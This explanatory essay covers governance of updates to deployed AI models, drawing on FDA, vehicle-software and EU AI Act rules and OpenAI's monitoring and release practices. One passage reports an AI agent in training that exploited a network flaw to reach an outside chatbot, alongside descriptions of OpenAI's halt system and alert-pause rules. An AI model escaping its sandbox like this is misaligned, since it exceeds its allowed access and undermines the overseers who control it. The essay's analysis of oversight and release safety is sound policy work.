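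Whether users should be able to stay on one version of a model depends largely on whether they can test new ones. A business with its own test cases gains a lot from this option, because it can check a new version before switching. Someone who chats with a model at home has no test cases, so staying on an old version would mostly mean keeping its known faults. Even a business should not be able to stay on an old version forever, since attackers would then have unlimited time to study it.

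### Rules for changing a product in use

Under the FDA's 2002 guide, the maker has to establish again that its software is valid after any change, even a small one. It must analyze how the change affects the whole system and then retest any unchanged parts that the change might have harmed, because "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact". OpenAI drew nearly the same lesson from GPT-4o, writing that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The regulation behind the FDA's guide changed on February 2, 2026, when the agency adopted an international standard for quality management, but it considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

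For some changes, a device maker also needs new permission from the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it for a new scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more nodules than the current one on a fixed set of scans.

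UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. Carmakers must have a certified system for managing updates. For each update, they must record its purpose, which of the car's systems it may affect and whether the vehicle's approval still holds. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

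A rule about process can't guarantee a sound update. Volvo has to meet Regulation 156 in Europe, but it still released the 2025 software that could disable the brakes of its cars in the United States. The software installed correctly, so a requirement to recover from failed installations would not have helped.

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these rules. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as part of a medical device, and requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep running it. Systems that keep learning after sale are exempt for changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists changes that may require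 a new assessment, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or any change in the system's purpose.

The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lives, report serious incidents (normally within 15 days), and correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. These duties have little force yet because amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk requirements. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, those requirements now start on December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

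*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, both of which have an interest in these rules. It points out two gaps, one of which resembles the Jeep recall, in which an update to one unit disrupted another. In CERRE's invented example, one hospital AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse, although nobody has changed it and no new assessment is due.

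The other gap concerns general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. They usually have no initial assessment for a defined purpose, so regulators have no baseline for judging whether a change is substantial. A separate part of the Act covers the most capable of these models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both that part and California's law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsider its safety reports at least every six months and to revise them if further training changes what a model can do. OpenAI made about five updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, so it could release two or three such updates between scheduled reviews.

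### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public use. OpenAI reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before each wider use, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before employees use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security limits. It also replays records of past programming sessions to see how the model behaves. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and looks again at the warnings its monitoring raised during staff use.

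This works like a staged rollout with three very different groups. It might miss a bad update to a product that is already public, because the update doesn't move the model to a wider audience. For example, a one-line edit to a system prompt, like the one that made Claude Code worse in April 2026, could fall outside these reviews.

OpenAI has also built a system, described in *Control Room*, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The system covers research but not the public service, where cutting off all output would interrupt many people's work.

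The 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to act. With most faults in public models, the steps before that take longer than switching off. The same was true on September 20, 2026, when an AI agent in training exploited a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the job until about two and a half hours had passed.

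OpenAI announced a rule in August that addresses this delay. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a job pauses if nobody has shown within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Either the rule didn't yet apply to the job in September or staff didn't follow it. Monitoring a model this closely takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of what the monitored work uses.

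### Practices that follow from past failures

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Providers can build regression tests from past incidents by saving the prompts that revealed each confirmed fault, writing variations, and running them all before every later release. They should run each prompt many times, because single runs miss many real changes. They should also keep some variations out of training, since a model trained on a test can pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. The tests have to cover the complete product, including its system prompt, filters and serving software, because faults like Grok's lie outside the model.

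**Version pinning.** Customers can avoid surprises like GPT-5.6 Sol's formatting errors if they can stay on a dated version while they test the next one. To be useful, pinning has to fix the filters and system prompt as well as the weights. If the provider must change one of these urgently, for example to block a newly discovered attack, it can tell pinned customers what it changed. Companies that build products on a model should pass this information on, since their customers may feed the output into another system, as in CERRE's hospital example.

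**Providers can keep an earlier version and test it.** A rollback can cause trouble, as when airlines lost a safety improvement because Airbus returned to older software. A provider can check that the earlier version still works by sending it a little traffic every week, with current tools and user data. The provider also needs a list of the known faults that a rollback would bring back.

AI providers could write rules in advance for when to stop a release. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, it measured hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the results did not usually block a release. A rule might hold any release that two testers independently object to until someone has investigated the objection. It should also name the person who decides and set a time limit, after which the release stops by default. Such a rule would cause some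 false alarms, which providers could count by recording how often testers objected to updates that turned out well.

Stop rules should also apply after release. If Anthropic had decided beforehand what level of complaints or what drop in test results would lead it to reverse Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, it might have done so sooner.

**Checks that the fix worked.** Volvo's first camera update reached more than 92 percent of the recalled cars but fixed so few, if any, that Volvo had to start again. A hosted update reaches everyone, so it is even easier to mistake delivery for a fix. The provider can measure how often the fault occurs before the fix, just after it and again some weeks later, and compare these rates with the rate in the version that preceded the fault. The tests should include situations unlike the original complaints, because Anthropic's training on blackmail scenarios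 did not help in situations unlike those scenarios.

Outside complaints are a further check, and it helps to pool them, as NHTSA did with complaints about Polestar's cameras. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 8 of the 16 AI-enabled devices with problem reports in both the FDA's database and European safety notices, compared with 22 of 826 devices with reports in neither. Part of this difference arises because companies issue many of the notices to announce a correction. People who use AI models, however, mostly complain to the provider or on social media, and no agency sorts those complaints or asks the company for an explanation.

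### A public record of updates

Recall files don't count all updates, but providers of AI models could, because they control their servers and can log every change. A useful record would include every update, even those that caused no trouble. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its release notes had included too little information about its updates.

| What the entry contains | What readers could learn from it |
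|---|---|
| Version number, with the date and share of traffic at each stage of the rollout | How many updates there were and how many people each one reached |
| The part that changed: weights, system prompt, filter or serving software | Which changes could explain a new complaint |
| The fault it was meant to fix, with a link to any earlier attempt | How often a fix needs another fix |
| Test items that improved and worsened, and known limitations | What the average score hides |
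| Dates when a new fault was first reported, recognized and removed | Detection time, and how long users had the fault |
| Result of a later check on the original fault | Whether the fix worked |
| Retirement date of the version it replaces | How long customers have to test |

The link to earlier attempts would prevent omissions like the one in Volvo's brake filing, which did not mention the camera recall. The record should also give each rollback its own entry, because a rollback changes the product for users just as any other update does.

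Providers would have reasonable objections. An entry about a security fix could show attackers where to look, so providers might have to withhold the details until the fix has been installed everywhere. A company may make dozens of small changes a day, and describing each one would bury the important ones. For minor changes, it could publish a monthly total and describe only those that later caused a fault, which would still let outsiders calculate a failure rate. Honest companies might also look worse than secretive ones at first, though a rule covering all large providers would reduce that disadvantage.

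Somebody outside the company would have to check the entries, since NHTSA's experience with repair counts shows that an unverified total can prove little. The FDA recommends independent review because "self-validation is extremely difficult". Outside reviewers already have some access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Assessors in that position could sample changes from the internal logs and check whether each one appears in the public record with the right dates.
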